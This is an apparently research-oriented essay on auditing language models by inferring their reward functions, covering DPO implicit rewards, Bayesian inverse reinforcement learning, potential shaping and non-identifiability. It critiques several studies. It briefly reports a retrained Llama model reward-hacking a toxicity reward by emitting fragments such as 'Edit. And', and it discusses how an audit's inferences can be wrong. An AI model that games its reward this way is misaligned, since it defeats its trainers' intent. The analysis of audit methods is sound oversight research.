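An auditor can't compute the log ratio without token probabilities, and the result is a number with no explanation. Beigi and colleagues object that DPO's implicit reward is inseparable from the policy's own probabilities, and they want a separate network whose parts an auditor can examine.

The obvious way to fit such a network is to choose the reward that makes the trained model's replies most probable under the exponential formula. That requires Z(x), a sum over every possible reply. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible replies of 20 tokens, so nobody can calculate it directly.

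Beigi and colleagues turn the problem into a guessing game, in which the network has to find the trained model's reply among K baseline replies, usually four. It gives each reply a score S, and the formula

P(reply i came from the trained model) = exp(Sᵢ) / [exp(S₀) + exp(S₁) + … + exp(S_K)]

turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the network to make the correct guess as probable as possible. This is a contrastive loss, since the network learns only from the contrast between the two models' replies.

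Bayes' theorem explains why the game recovers the reward. If reply i came from the trained model and the rest from the baseline, the probability of seeing this set of replies is

π*(yᵢ | x) × (the product of π₀(yⱼ | x) over all the other replies)

Replacing π* with the exponential formula turns this into exp(R(x, yᵢ)/β) / Z(x), multiplied by the baseline probabilities of all the replies, including yᵢ. Z(x) and the product of baseline probabilities are the same whichever reply came from the trained model, so they cancel when the observer compares the possibilities. The probability that yᵢ came from the trained model is then exp(R(x, yᵢ)/β) divided by the sum of exp(R(x, yⱼ)/β) over all the replies yⱼ in the set. The best possible score S is therefore R/β plus a constant that can differ between prompts.

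The count of 300 pairs against 90 is the simplest version of this game, with one reply from each model. It gave the same gap as the table, 1.20, without token probabilities or a normalising constant. However, the network can learn little about replies that neither model gives, so its scores for them are extrapolations.

### A test on two small language models

Joselowitz and colleagues tested maximum margin fitting on two Pythia models, open language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Both are small even compared with the 7-billion-parameter model that Beigi and colleagues mainly used. Joselowitz and colleagues built the training reward themselves from a toxicity classifier, so that they could compare it with the reward they inferred. Less toxic text received a higher reward. They trained both models on this reward with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement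 learning algorithm, and then tried to infer it from the models' output.

They used the baseline model's hidden representation of each text as the features, meaning the activations the network computes as it processes the text. The inferred reward is a weighted sum of these activations plus a constant. Joselowitz and colleagues favour a weighted sum because an observer can read each weight as a judgement on a meaningful feature. That is true of hand-picked features such as sentiment or slurs, but an activation has no obvious meaning, so an auditor could not read these weights as a list of preferences.

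The researchers paired non-toxic text from the trained model with toxic text from the baseline. If g is the reward of the non-toxic text minus the reward of the toxic text, the loss for each pair is

−g  if g is positive
−2g  if g is negative

A correct gap of 3 gives a loss of −3, while a gap of 3 in the wrong direction gives a loss of +6. This asymmetry makes the fit more sensitive to toxic text that scores too high. Widening a correct gap always lowers the loss, so the scores can grow without limit unless the researchers cap the weights or set a stopping rule. The formula also doesn't determine which score should count as zero. Adding 100 to every score leaves every gap unchanged, but it can change how single texts are classified.

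The researchers first tried the procedure on a toy problem with 500 sentences of the form "The {entity} is {adjective}", half of them with toxic adjectives. After fine-tuning on these sentences, the 70M model produced 151 toxic adjectives, 217 non-toxic ones and 132 words on neither list. They then trained it with a reward of about +0.5 for a non-toxic adjective and −0.5 for a toxic one, plus random noise. After this training, the model produced 499 non-toxic adjectives and no toxic ones.

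The reward they inferred from this change sorted the original sentences with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90. Precision is the share of selected sentences that belong to the target class, and recall is the share of the target class that the method selects. Selecting every sentence would have given a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1.00. Precision was 0.64 without toxic examples and peaked at 0.74 as the researchers added some. Adding more non-toxic examples to a fixed number of toxic ones made the results worse, which suggests that clear contrasts help an observer more than a larger number of examples.

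The toy problem also shows how real training can depart from the exponential formula. The trained model used only 31 non-toxic adjectives, down from 50, although they all received the same reward on average. Under the exact solution, every non-toxic adjective would have become more probable by the same factor. An observer who computed log ratios would find preferences among the non-toxic adjectives, though the training reward included no such preferences.

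In the main experiment, the researchers used a balanced set of labelled comments, many of them from discussions among Wikipedia editors. The best reward inferred from the 70M model classified comments as toxic or non-toxic with 84.15% accuracy, and the best one from the 410M model reached 88.52%. Both slightly outperformed the training reward. The paper's error analysis of the test set implies lower accuracies. The 70M reward recognised 99.2% of non-toxic comments but only 50% of toxic ones, while the 410M reward recognised 74.0% of non-toxic comments and 95.2% of toxic ones. With equal numbers of each kind, overall accuracy would be about 74.6% for the 70M reward and 84.6% for the 410M reward.

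Joselowitz and colleagues repeated the analysis on control models whose RLHF had failed, leaving their toxicity almost unchanged. The reward inferred from the 70M control classified every comment as non-toxic. The one from the 410M control recognised 97.6% of non-toxic comments but only 18.4% of toxic ones. In the paper's examples, the 70M control's reward gave a polite notice about deleting a page 424.20 and an obscene complaint 425.69. No cut-off between toxic and non-toxic could have classified both correctly, because the complaint scored higher.

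The researchers also used the inferred rewards to train new models. At 70M parameters, the model trained on the inferred reward had a toxicity probability of 3.49% on a standard set of prompts, lower than that of the model trained on the original reward. At 410M, the model trained on the original reward had a toxicity probability of 23.49%. The one trained on the inferred reward was slightly more toxic, but still less toxic than the model before RLHF.

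### Training reward or toxicity classifier

Joselowitz and colleagues conclude that their method extracts rewards that closely approximate the original training objective, but they could have obtained most of their results without recovering the training reward. Their pairs set non-toxic text against toxic text, so the fitted function only had to tell the two apart. Anyone could fit a similar function to labelled comments without studying a trained model. The researchers then measured accuracy against toxicity labels, which tests how well the function detects toxicity. In a real audit, the auditor would not know beforehand that the hidden reward was about toxicity, and sorting the replies by toxicity would build the answer into the data.

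The inferred reward also outperformed the training reward, which is awkward for their conclusion. The training reward was an imperfect classifier, and a faithful copy would make the same mistakes, so the inferred reward could only be more accurate by disagreeing with the function it was supposed to recover. On the test set, the 410M reward agreed with the training reward on 72.0% of comments. It was right and the training reward wrong on 14.6%, and the reverse was true on the remaining 13.4%.

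The 72.0% agreement is also less impressive than it seems. The failed 70M control classified every comment as non-toxic and still agreed with the training reward 64.2% of the time, because the training reward classified that share of comments as non-toxic. The inferred and training rewards classified toxicity with accuracies of 84.6% and 83.4%. If their errors were independent, they would agree on about 73% of comments, so the observed agreement gives no sign that the inferred reward had learned the training reward's particular errors.

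The 410M reward classified too many comments as toxic, so a badly placed cut-off could be hiding some similarity. Correlations between the two sets of scores don't depend on a cut-off, but for the 70M model Joselowitz and colleagues found them low and unstable over 30 rounds of fitting. They argue that correlation alone is a poor measure of an inferred reward's quality. That is fair if the aim is to detect toxicity, but if the aim is to recover the training reward, correlation with it is much more relevant than accuracy.

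The researchers also compared the rewards on comments they had edited. When they paraphrased a polite deletion notice, the training reward barely changed, from 5.21 to 5.28, but the inferred rewards fell by more than half, the 70M reward from 14.29 to 6.62 and the 410M reward from 18.28 to 7.75. Removing a mild insult from another comment raised the training reward from 1.28 to 4.13 and the 410M reward from −8.74 to −2.27, but the 70M reward only rose from 1.37 to 1.39. These are only a handful of examples, but they show that both inferred rewards can change a lot after an edit that barely affects the training reward, and that the 70M reward can stay almost the same after an edit that raises it.

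The controls are the best evidence that the inferred reward depends on how the trained model behaves, and not only on how the pairs were sorted. If sorting were enough, the fit should have succeeded on the badly trained models too, and it did not. But a toxicity classifier also needs examples that differ in toxicity, and Joselowitz and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of such a difference between the models before and after RLHF. The controls show that the method needs successful training, which is a useful warning for auditors, but they do not show which function it finds when training has succeeded.

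Retraining doesn't show whether the inferred reward matches the original either, since any good toxicity classifier could serve as a reward for producing less toxic text. The 70M result, where the inferred reward did better than the original, is easier to explain if the two functions were different. Repeated fits with the same settings also gave different rewards, so there may be no single inferred function to compare with the original.

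Researchers could get a clearer answer by adding a bonus to the training reward for something unrelated to toxicity, such as mentioning the weather. They would train the model until it mentioned the weather more often, then fit a reward to its replies without sorting them first. Toxicity labels contain no information about this bonus, so if the inferred reward also favoured mentioning the weather, that preference could only have come from the model's behaviour.

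## Handling the many reward functions that fit equally well

Joselowitz and colleagues found that the rewards they inferred changed between stages of a single fitting run. More data might reduce this variation, but several reward functions would still fit perfectly even with unlimited data and the right behavioural model. This problem is called non-identifiability.

How much it matters depends on what the observer wants to know. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make this precise. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, and g(R) the answer it gives to the observer's question. The ambiguity in the data is harmless if

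f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for any two reward functions R₁ and R₂. An auditor who asks whether the chat model favours padded answers over direct ones, on prompts like those already collected, can use any reward that fits. An auditor who asks what the model would do with a new set of tools may get a different answer from each.

### Constants and scale

If every reply to a prompt counts as a single action, adding the same constant to all the rewards doesn't change the differences between them, so the behaviour stays the same. Adding 10 to each of the chat model's inferred rewards would change the reward for a refusal from −0.69 to 9.31, so an auditor shouldn't conclude from a positive reward alone that the model favours refusals.

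A constant does matter when the observer adds it to every step and the system can choose how many steps to take. In the token-by-token framing, a bonus of 0.01 per token rewards padding, because it gives a 500-token reply four points more than a 100-token reply.

An auditor can rank a model's replies without knowing the scale of its rewards, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the order. But if the scale or β is unknown, the auditor can't compare the strength of two models' preferences.

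Noise in the system's choices helps to determine the scale of its rewards. A system that always chose the better reply would reveal only the order of the rewards, but if it errs more often when two rewards are close, its error rates also reveal the sizes of the gaps. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons can therefore carry more information than perfect ones. The proof requires that the noise has exactly the assumed form, that β is known, and that the observer has enough data to measure each probability.

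### Potential shaping in a corridor

In tasks with several steps, an observer can also move reward from one step to another without affecting behaviour. For example, an agent in a corridor with three positions (start, middle and goal) receives a reward of 1 for entering the goal, which ends the task, and 0 for every other move. The discount factor is 0.9, so each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. If the agent walks straight to the goal, its return (the discounted total of its rewards) is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

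Now give each position s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for every move to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where a is the action, s′ is the position it leads to and γ is the discount. This is potential shaping. The potential of a final position has to be zero, but the observer can choose the others freely. With potentials of 0, 2 and 0 for the start, middle and goal, the two moves earn

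start to middle: 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8
middle to goal: 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −1

The return is 1.8 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.9, the same as before. Someone who read the shaped reward one step at a time would conclude that the agent values the middle of the corridor and suffers a penalty for reaching the goal. But the agent still walks to the goal, because its alternatives at the middle are worse:

| Plan at the middle | First reward, original | First reward, shaped | Return, original | Return, shaped |
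|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the goal | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Wait one step, then enter | 0 | −0.2 | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| Go back, then walk to the goal | 0 | −2 | 0.81 | −1.19 |

Shaping has subtracted 2, the potential of the middle, from every return in the table. The gaps between the plans are unchanged, so a noisy agent would also make the same mistakes equally often under either reward. An action's advantage is therefore safer for auditors to report than the reward for a single step. The advantage is the action's expected return minus the policy's average expected return at that point, and shaping does not affect it.

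The token scores in *Beyond Imitation* have the same weakness as the shaped rewards.

Potential shaping is harmless for predicting behaviour and for training a new agent as long as the discount stays the same, even if the corridor's layout changes. Suppose the observer uses the shaped reward to predict an agent with a discount of 0.5. Waiting at the middle forever would give a total reward of −0.2 / (1 − 0.5) = −0.4, while entering the goal would give −1, so the observer would predict that the agent stops halfway. Under the original reward, the agent still goes to the goal.

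Watching the agent walk would never reveal which reward is the original, but offering it a direct choice could. Under the original reward, the agent would rather step from the middle into the goal than do nothing, because the step earns 1 and doing nothing earns 0. Under the shaped reward, it would rather do nothing. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons between fragments of behaviour, including single steps and empty fragments, determine the reward of every possible move. However, an AI system's answers to such offers may not follow the same reward as its actions. Zhou and Ackerman's models chose consistently between outcomes but worked no harder for the ones they ranked highly.

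### Uncertain outcomes and changed environments

Suppose the floor in front of the goal is slippery, so a step from the middle reaches the goal half the time and otherwise sends the agent back to the start. The agent has to decide whether to step before it knows the outcome, so only the average reward of the two outcomes affects its decision. An observer can redistribute reward between the outcomes without changing the agent's behaviour, as long as the average stays the same. The last column of this table shows the average if someone dries the floor and the step succeeds 90% of the time.

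| Reward for reaching the goal | Reward for slipping | Average on the wet floor | Average on the dry floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| −1 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.7 |

All three rewards fit the behaviour on the wet floor equally well. On the dry floor, an agent with the third reward would do better to stand still than to approach the goal.

Skalse and colleagues show that if an action's outcome probabilities change, then for any average reward we choose, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that average reward in the new environment. Redistribution therefore doesn't affect predictions of behaviour in the same environment, but it can make predictions in a different one badly wrong. An observer can rule out redistribution by assuming that the reward depends only on the situation and the action, but the behaviour provides no evidence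 for that assumption.

This problem doesn't arise for a model that only writes text, because adding a token to a text has one possible result. It does arise for an agent that runs commands, since a command may succeed or fail, and the failure rate may differ between an auditor's test environment and a live system. Collecting behaviour at several failure rates would help. In the floor example, average rewards of 0.5 on the wet floor and 0.9 on the dry one are possible only if reaching the goal earns 1 and slipping earns 0, apart from potential shaping.

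Economists have the same problem when they infer preferences from choices over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares economists' methods with IRL and describes two applications that differ in how much ambiguity they can tolerate. In one, researchers inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and used them to recommend better routes. The recommendations apply to much the same roads as the data, so a reward that fits the trips may be good enough. In the other, economists inferred Danish households' preferences about cars under some of the world's highest taxes on new ones, then predicted the effects of a tax cut. Denmark had little history of lower rates to check against, so the prediction depends heavily on which of the fitting rewards the economists chose. An auditor predicting how a model will behave after deployment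 is in a position closer to that of the economists in the Danish study.

### Features that never vary

If the chat model and its baseline both answer every collected prompt in English, the weight on "replies in English" could be anything, because the feature adds the same amount to every reply and so never affects a comparison. The arbitrary weight will affect the prediction the first time a prompt makes French a serious option. Skalse and colleagues give the more general result that the reward of any transition the system can never reach is completely unconstrained.

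When two features always vary together, an observer can't tell how much the reward depends on each. Suppose every extra 100 words of padding brings exactly one extra caveat. A reward of 2 per caveat then fits as well as a reward of 2 per 100 words, or a reward of 1 per caveat plus 1 per 100 words. All three correctly predict that the model will pad, but their predictions differ if an instruction bans caveats. More prompts of the same kind wouldn't show which reward is right, so the observer needs prompts where padding and caveats don't increase together.

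### Sixty reward models from one procedure

Joselowitz and colleagues saw this ambiguity when they fitted a reward to the 70M Pythia model for 60 epochs (rounds of training) and kept the reward model from each. They compared eight of these reward models, all with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) above 0.80. Three gave toxic comments strongly negative rewards, three gave non-toxic comments strongly positive ones, and two had the best overall precision. Seven rewards from a badly trained control model also varied, though all scored 0.69, close to the 0.67 that putting every comment in the same class can score on a balanced set.

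The researchers call this non-identifiability "a strength", because the range of rewards reflects the variability of human preferences and lets a practitioner choose the one that suits the task. Their experiment gives little support for this claim, because the training reward came from a single toxicity classifier and there was no range of human preferences for the eight rewards to reflect.

The difference between the first two groups may not be real. Suppose one reward function gives non-toxic replies 2 and toxic replies −8, and another gives them 8 and −2. The first looks strict and the second generous, but they differ only by a constant of 6, so both would train the same model under the same KL penalty.

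Letting the practitioner choose is reasonable if the aim is to train a new model. But an audit is meant to find out what the existing model favours, and an auditor who chose the most convenient answer would defeat that purpose. Joselowitz and colleagues also suggest limiting the range of the rewards. This would help with scale, but the strict and generous rewards would both fit within the same limits.

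Keeping several rewards is still better than reporting one as if it were unique. If all eight score one reply above another, the auditor can be more confident in that ranking than if only four did. But these rewards come from successive stages of one fitting process, so they are probably more alike than a fair sample of all the rewards that fit would be.

### The Alignment Auditor's distribution over rewards

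Bou and colleagues' audit method (ICLR 2026) estimates how plausible each reward function is instead of selecting one. This approach, called Bayesian IRL, starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over reward functions, and updates it using the observed behaviour to produce a posterior distribution. The researchers tested the method on six language models, with between 70 million and about a billion parameters, that they had trained to be less toxic using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They later added a test with a helpfulness reward.

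Bou and colleagues compute the features φ(y) in their weighted sum, w · φ(y), from the model's internal activations. They average the activations over the reply, then rescale them so that each feature has a mean of zero and the same spread on the training data. The prior for each weight is a normal distribution centred on zero, with the same variance for every weight, so before seeing any behaviour the researchers do not expect one feature to matter more than another.

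In each pair of replies, the trained model's reply counts as preferred to the baseline's, with a probability that follows the Bradley–Terry model:

P = 1 / [1 + exp(−α · w · Δφ)]

Here Δφ is the difference between the features of the two replies, and α is a fixed number that sets how sharply P changes with it. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the product of these probabilities over all the pairs.

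This posterior has no simple formula, so the researchers approximate it by variational inference. They give each weight an independent normal distribution, then adjust the means and variances to bring the combined distribution as close as possible to the true posterior, as measured by KL divergence.

Bou and colleagues split the pairs into five equal rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. After each round they measure the posterior's spread with the log-determinant of its covariance, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the variances. For the one-billion-parameter Llama model, the spread fell in every round, and the accuracy and calibration of the predictions improved. (Predictions are well calibrated if, for example, those made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.) The researchers interpret the narrowing as direct evidence that non-identifiability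 is shrinking. They add that a wider posterior would be a sign of conflicting evidence or misspecification.

### Why the posterior narrows

The posterior in this model would narrow whatever the data were. At the best fit, the variance of each weight changes between rounds according to

1 / new variance = 1 / old variance + α² · E[Σ (Δφ)² · P(1 − P)]

The sum runs over the pairs in the round, Δφ is the difference in that feature, and E is the average over the fitted distribution of weights. Differentiating the variational objective with respect to the variance and setting the result to zero gives the formula. No term in the sum can be negative, so no variance can grow from one round to the next, even if the new pairs contradict the old ones. A wider posterior would mean that the optimiser had not reached the best fit.

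The posterior also narrows when the behavioural model is wrong. Suppose a system chooses between padded and direct answers and always takes the first option without reading it. The observer happens to list the padded answer first in 75% of cases and leaves position out of the behavioural model. If α and the prior variance are both 1 and the only feature records padding, the fitted weight after 400 choices is about 1.1, with a standard deviation of 0.11. After 1,600 choices the standard deviation falls to 0.06, so the observer has become more certain of a preference for padding that the system doesn't have.

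*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* warns that any behavioural model of a person is likely to be partly wrong, and there is no obvious reason to expect better for language models. The improvements in accuracy and calibration are stronger evidence than the narrowing, because a bad model can fail those tests. In this example, however, accuracy and calibration would also look fine until the observer changed the order of the options.

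The approximation has another flaw, which matters even when the behavioural model is right. In the earlier case where length and caveats always rise together, if the two features are on the same scale, the data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference. The exact posterior therefore stays wide along the difference, which an approximation with independent weights can't represent. Given enough data to shrink the approximate standard deviation of each weight from 1 to 0.10, the exact standard deviation would still be 0.71. The log-determinant would fall sharply, but the observer still couldn't tell which feature the system favours. Averaged activations are usually correlated, so the features that Bou and colleagues use are likely to have this problem.

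### Uncertainty about single replies

The posterior also gives an uncertainty for each prediction, which Bou and colleagues divide into disagreement between plausible reward functions and randomness in the choice itself. Suppose a reply has a 90% chance of winning under half of the plausible reward functions and a 10% chance under the other half. The average is 50%, but the uncertainty comes mostly from disagreement, which more data could reduce. If the chance were 50% under every plausible reward function, the uncertainty would come from the choice itself.

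The researchers report a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of a text's inferred reward and its distance from the training data, and conclude that the method reliably flags text on which the reward can't be trusted. Most of this correlation follows from the form of the model. With independent weights, the variance of the reward is

σ₁²φ₁² + σ₂²φ₂² + …

where φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the text's features and σ₁², σ₂² are the variances of their weights. The rescaled features average zero on the training data, so if the variances are roughly equal, this sum is proportional to the squared distance from the average training text. The variances are exactly equal in the prior, so the reward variance would follow this distance before the method had seen any behaviour. The researchers use the Mahalanobis distance, which also allows for correlations between features, so the match is not automatic.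 The warning is still useful, but an auditor could compute the distance without inferring a reward at all.

In another probe, the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts and found higher uncertainty about the replies. They reason that a reward that relied on such a keyword would be overconfident. The test works only for keywords the auditor thinks to try. If training had made the chat model open its best answers with "Certainly", that word would appear often in the pairs, and the posterior would assign it a positive weight with little uncertainty.

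Over the rounds, predictions about which reply came from the trained model became almost certain. This is a little suspicious because the baselines had produced toxic text only about 12% to 26% of the time on a set of high-risk prompts, so most pairs probably contained no toxic reply. The toxicity classifier gives continuous scores, so it may distinguish between two acceptable replies, but the inferred reward may also have picked up differences in style unrelated to toxicity.

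### Retraining on the inferred reward

As a final check, Bou and colleagues retrained the baseline, using the mean of the posterior as the reward. With the reward from the first round, training was unstable and the Llama model learned to hack the reward, avoiding toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". It wrote fluent text when trained with the rewards from rounds two to five, and became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the original classifier.

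This is the most informative of their tests, because reinforcement learning pushes the model toward high-scoring text that neither of the original models would have written. Two rewards can give the same scores to every collected reply and still give different scores to a string like "Edit. And". The researchers credit the improvement after round one to the narrower posterior. But retraining used only the posterior's mean, so its width had no effect, and the later rewards also used two to five times as much data. An ordinary fit to all five rounds at once might have done as well. In exact Bayesian inference, dividing the data into rounds does not change the final posterior.

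A better use of the distribution would be to draw several rewards from it and train a model on each. If the models behaved alike, the remaining ambiguity would not matter for training. If one wrote fluent text and another wrote fragments, the auditor would know that the data had not determined the reward well enough, however narrow the posterior looked. The draws would have to come from a posterior that preserves the correlations between weights, because one that treats the weights as independent would leave out many of the rewards most likely to produce different behavior.

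## Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from imperfect choice

Several reward functions can fit the same behaviour even when the observer knows exactly how the system turns preferences into choices. In practice the observer doesn't know this, and has to infer both the preferences and the way they become choices from the same behaviour. A chat model that pads 60% of its answers may favour padding, or it may favour short answers and be bad at producing them.

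### A reward and a planner

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats behaviour as the result of two unknowns, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all of the agent's skill, errors and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. In these terms, a behavioural model is the observer's assumption about the planner. The paper concerns machines that learn what people want, but its argument applies to any agent.

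Every reward function belongs to some pair that fits, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and returns π. For a policy that takes one definite action in each situation, three pairs are especially easy to construct:

| Agent | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other | Picks the highest reward |
| Minimiser | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other | Picks the lowest reward |
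| Agent without preferences | 0 for every action | Returns π whatever the reward |

These agents behave identically in every situation, so more data can't separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy. The problem is worse than the ambiguity in the corridor, where a direct offer could have distinguished the original reward from the shaped one.

The ambiguity is also dangerous for anyone who acts on an inferred reward. If we assume nothing about the planner, any policy that a second machine follows on the agent's behalf will be bad under some reward function that fits the agent's behaviour. Under that reward function, the policy can fall short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

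### Why the simplest explanation does not win

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. A program that produces a fitting pair needs only one more short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to produce π. A program that produces π needs only a few more lines to produce any of the pairs in the table. If c is the length of these additions, then

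K(pair in the table) ≤ K(π) + c ≤ K(any pair that fits) + 2c

so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the ones in the table. It is also easy to turn any sensible pair into its opposite, by putting one minus sign in front of the reward and another inside the planner. For every explanation of a system's behaviour, there is one of about the same length in which the system has the opposite preferences.

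Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that sensible explanations of human behaviour are longer than the ones in the table, because they have to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and it may not hold for AI systems. The sensible explanation of a chess program could be short, with winning as the reward and searching a fixed number of moves ahead as the planner. But the program's policy would then have a short description too, so the pairs in the table would be about as short as the sensible explanation.

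Using another measure of simplicity does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the result still holds when the measure counts computing time as well as program length. The result does depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language that expresses their favourite explanation in a single character, but choosing that language would amount to choosing the explanation.

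### Three readings of a padded answer

The chat model chooses at random, so its case needs probabilities. On the harmless question used earlier, its log odds of padding over a direct answer are 0.69. Suppose the planner adds a bias b towards padding, whatever the rewards are:

log odds of padding over a direct answer = R(padded) − R(direct) + b

Many combinations of reward and bias add up to 0.69:

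| Reading | R(padded) − R(direct) | Bias b |
|---|---|---|
| The model likes padding | 0.69 | 0 |
| It prefers brevity but chooses badly | −1.00 | 1.69 |
| It pads from habit | 0 | 0.69 |

A Bradley–Terry fit sets b to zero, so it always implies that the model likes padding. Comparing the model with its baseline doesn't separate preference from habit either. RLHF raised the log odds of padding by 1.20, but it could have done so by changing what the model favours or by strengthening a habit.

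The readings predict different behaviour once the observer specifies when the bias, b, applies. The bias may come from writing word by word, where one stock phrase leads to the next, and disappear when the model chooses between two finished drafts. Under that assumption, b is zero for the choice between drafts, and a model that likes padding would choose the padded draft 67% of the time, one that prefers brevity 27%, and one that pads from habit 50%.

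An auditor could also offer the model a tool that trims its replies. The model should tend to use the tool if it prefers brevity and leave it alone if it prefers padding. A third test is to ask for answers in an unfamiliar format where the usual filler phrases don't fit. A model that prefers padding should find new ways to pad, while padding that comes from a habit of using those phrases should decrease.

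Suppose the model picks the padded draft 27% of the time. The obvious explanation is that it prefers brevity, but it could also like padding and have a bias of −1.69 against it when judging drafts. The second explanation is plausible because the model's training data probably contains a lot of advice to write concisely. Armstrong and Mindermann's result guarantees that some explanation of this kind will fit any further tests, since each test only adds to the policy that the planner has to reproduce. The draft test supports the brevity explanation only if the auditor assumes that the model is less biased when judging drafts than when writing them.

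### Assumptions that separate the readings

Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this one normative, because they concern what counts as reasonable choice and can't come from observation alone. Every fitted reward depends on some of them. For example, the sign of α in the reward model of Bou and colleagues is an assumption. If α were negative and the signs of all the weights were reversed, the model would fit equally well but would describe a system that tends to choose what it likes least.

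Some normative assumptions are hard to dispute. Wang and colleagues made one when they separated position bias from preference. The choices alone would fit equally well with a model that prefers whichever option comes first, but almost nobody would describe the model that way. The assumption that a model pads its answers because of bias rather than preference is much easier to dispute, and an auditor who makes it should state it explicitly.

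Biases can be measured in AI systems in a way that isn't possible with people. An auditor who has the baseline model could train several copies of it on known rewards, including one for brevity. If the copy rewarded for brevity still padded its answers more than the exponential formula predicts, the excess would be an estimate of the bias. The auditor could apply this estimate to the target system only by assuming that the target's training had left the same bias.

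Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker game between Alice and Bob. Alice holds a full house, kings over tens. Only four tens, an unlikely hand, would beat her, but Bob has been betting as if he had them. Alice calls. She may want money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. These rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same call, so the call alone doesn't show which one she has. An auditor of an AI system can also look inside the system.

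If Alice were a computer program, its code could show whether she wants to win or lose. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this works only if the variables represent what their names suggest. A neural network's activations have no names, so researchers have to establish what they represent by experiment, as Mini and colleagues did for the maze network.

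### Which errors leave the inferred reward usable

Any behavioural model an observer chooses will be partly wrong. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Skalse asks whether the resulting error in the inferred reward is proportional to the error in the model. If it isn't, Skalse writes, "we should probably give up on IRL".

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) identified which errors are harmless for three common behavioural models: optimal choice, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(α · Q), where Q is the highest long-run reward the agent could expect after that action. Boltzmann rationality extends the Bradley–Terry model to multi-step tasks. A maximum causal entropy agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied.

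| Assumed model | Harmless errors if only the best policy matters | Harmless errors if the ranking of all policies matters |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the system takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong α |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus |

Assuming Boltzmann-rational choice is much less restrictive than assuming optimal choice. An auditor who does so doesn't need the right formula for the chat model's mistakes, as long as the chat model gives its preferred reply more often than any other. This condition fails if the chat model prefers brevity but pads most of its answers. This result therefore doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, because it assumes that the system usually does what it prefers.

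None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics (the probabilities of each action's outcomes). Skalse and Abate (2022) required the inferred reward to give exactly the right best policies, and presumed that a nearly correct discount factor or nearly correct dynamics would give similar policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that this is not guaranteed. They used a distance between reward functions that is 0 when two functions rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite ways. The distance between the inferred and true reward functions cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5, however small the error in the discount factor or the dynamics.

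Potential shaping shows how this can happen, because it is harmless only if the observer assumes the right discount. If the observer assumes 0.99 when the system's real discount is 0.98, a potential of 1,000 at one position leaves an extra reward of (0.99 − 0.98) × 1,000 = 10 for entering that position.

Errors about dynamics work in a similar way. Suppose the observer thinks that a step on the slippery floor succeeds 50% of the time. Rewards of −49 for reaching the goal and 50 for slipping then fit the behaviour as well as rewards of 1 and 0, because both pairs average 0.5 per step. If the true success rate is 51%, the first pair averages −0.49 and the second averages 0.51.

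These examples need extreme rewards, and Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the allowed rewards might avoid some of the worst cases, if the true reward is still allowed. But ordinary rewards can also lead to large errors in long tasks. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a larger reward 100 steps later. The later reward must be about 2.7, but an observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.98 would infer about 7.5.

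Auditors who treat each reply as a single action avoid both problems, because nothing follows the reply. Auditors of agents face both problems and also have to consider what the agent believes about its situation, which may differ from the facts. For example, Claude Opus 4 acted as if it had run out of coins when it had not.

Skalse and Abate also show that an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can lead to an almost completely wrong reward. This is less alarming than it sounds, because their measure of distance between rewards ignores the rewards' size. If a model pads 50.1% of its answers and the auditor's sample shows 49.9%, the inferred preference has the wrong sign. Their measure counts this as a complete reversal, but an auditor would see a gap close to zero and report that the model is nearly indifferent. Near-indifference is harder to notice in tasks with several steps,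 because large shaping terms can hide how little the remaining differences matter.

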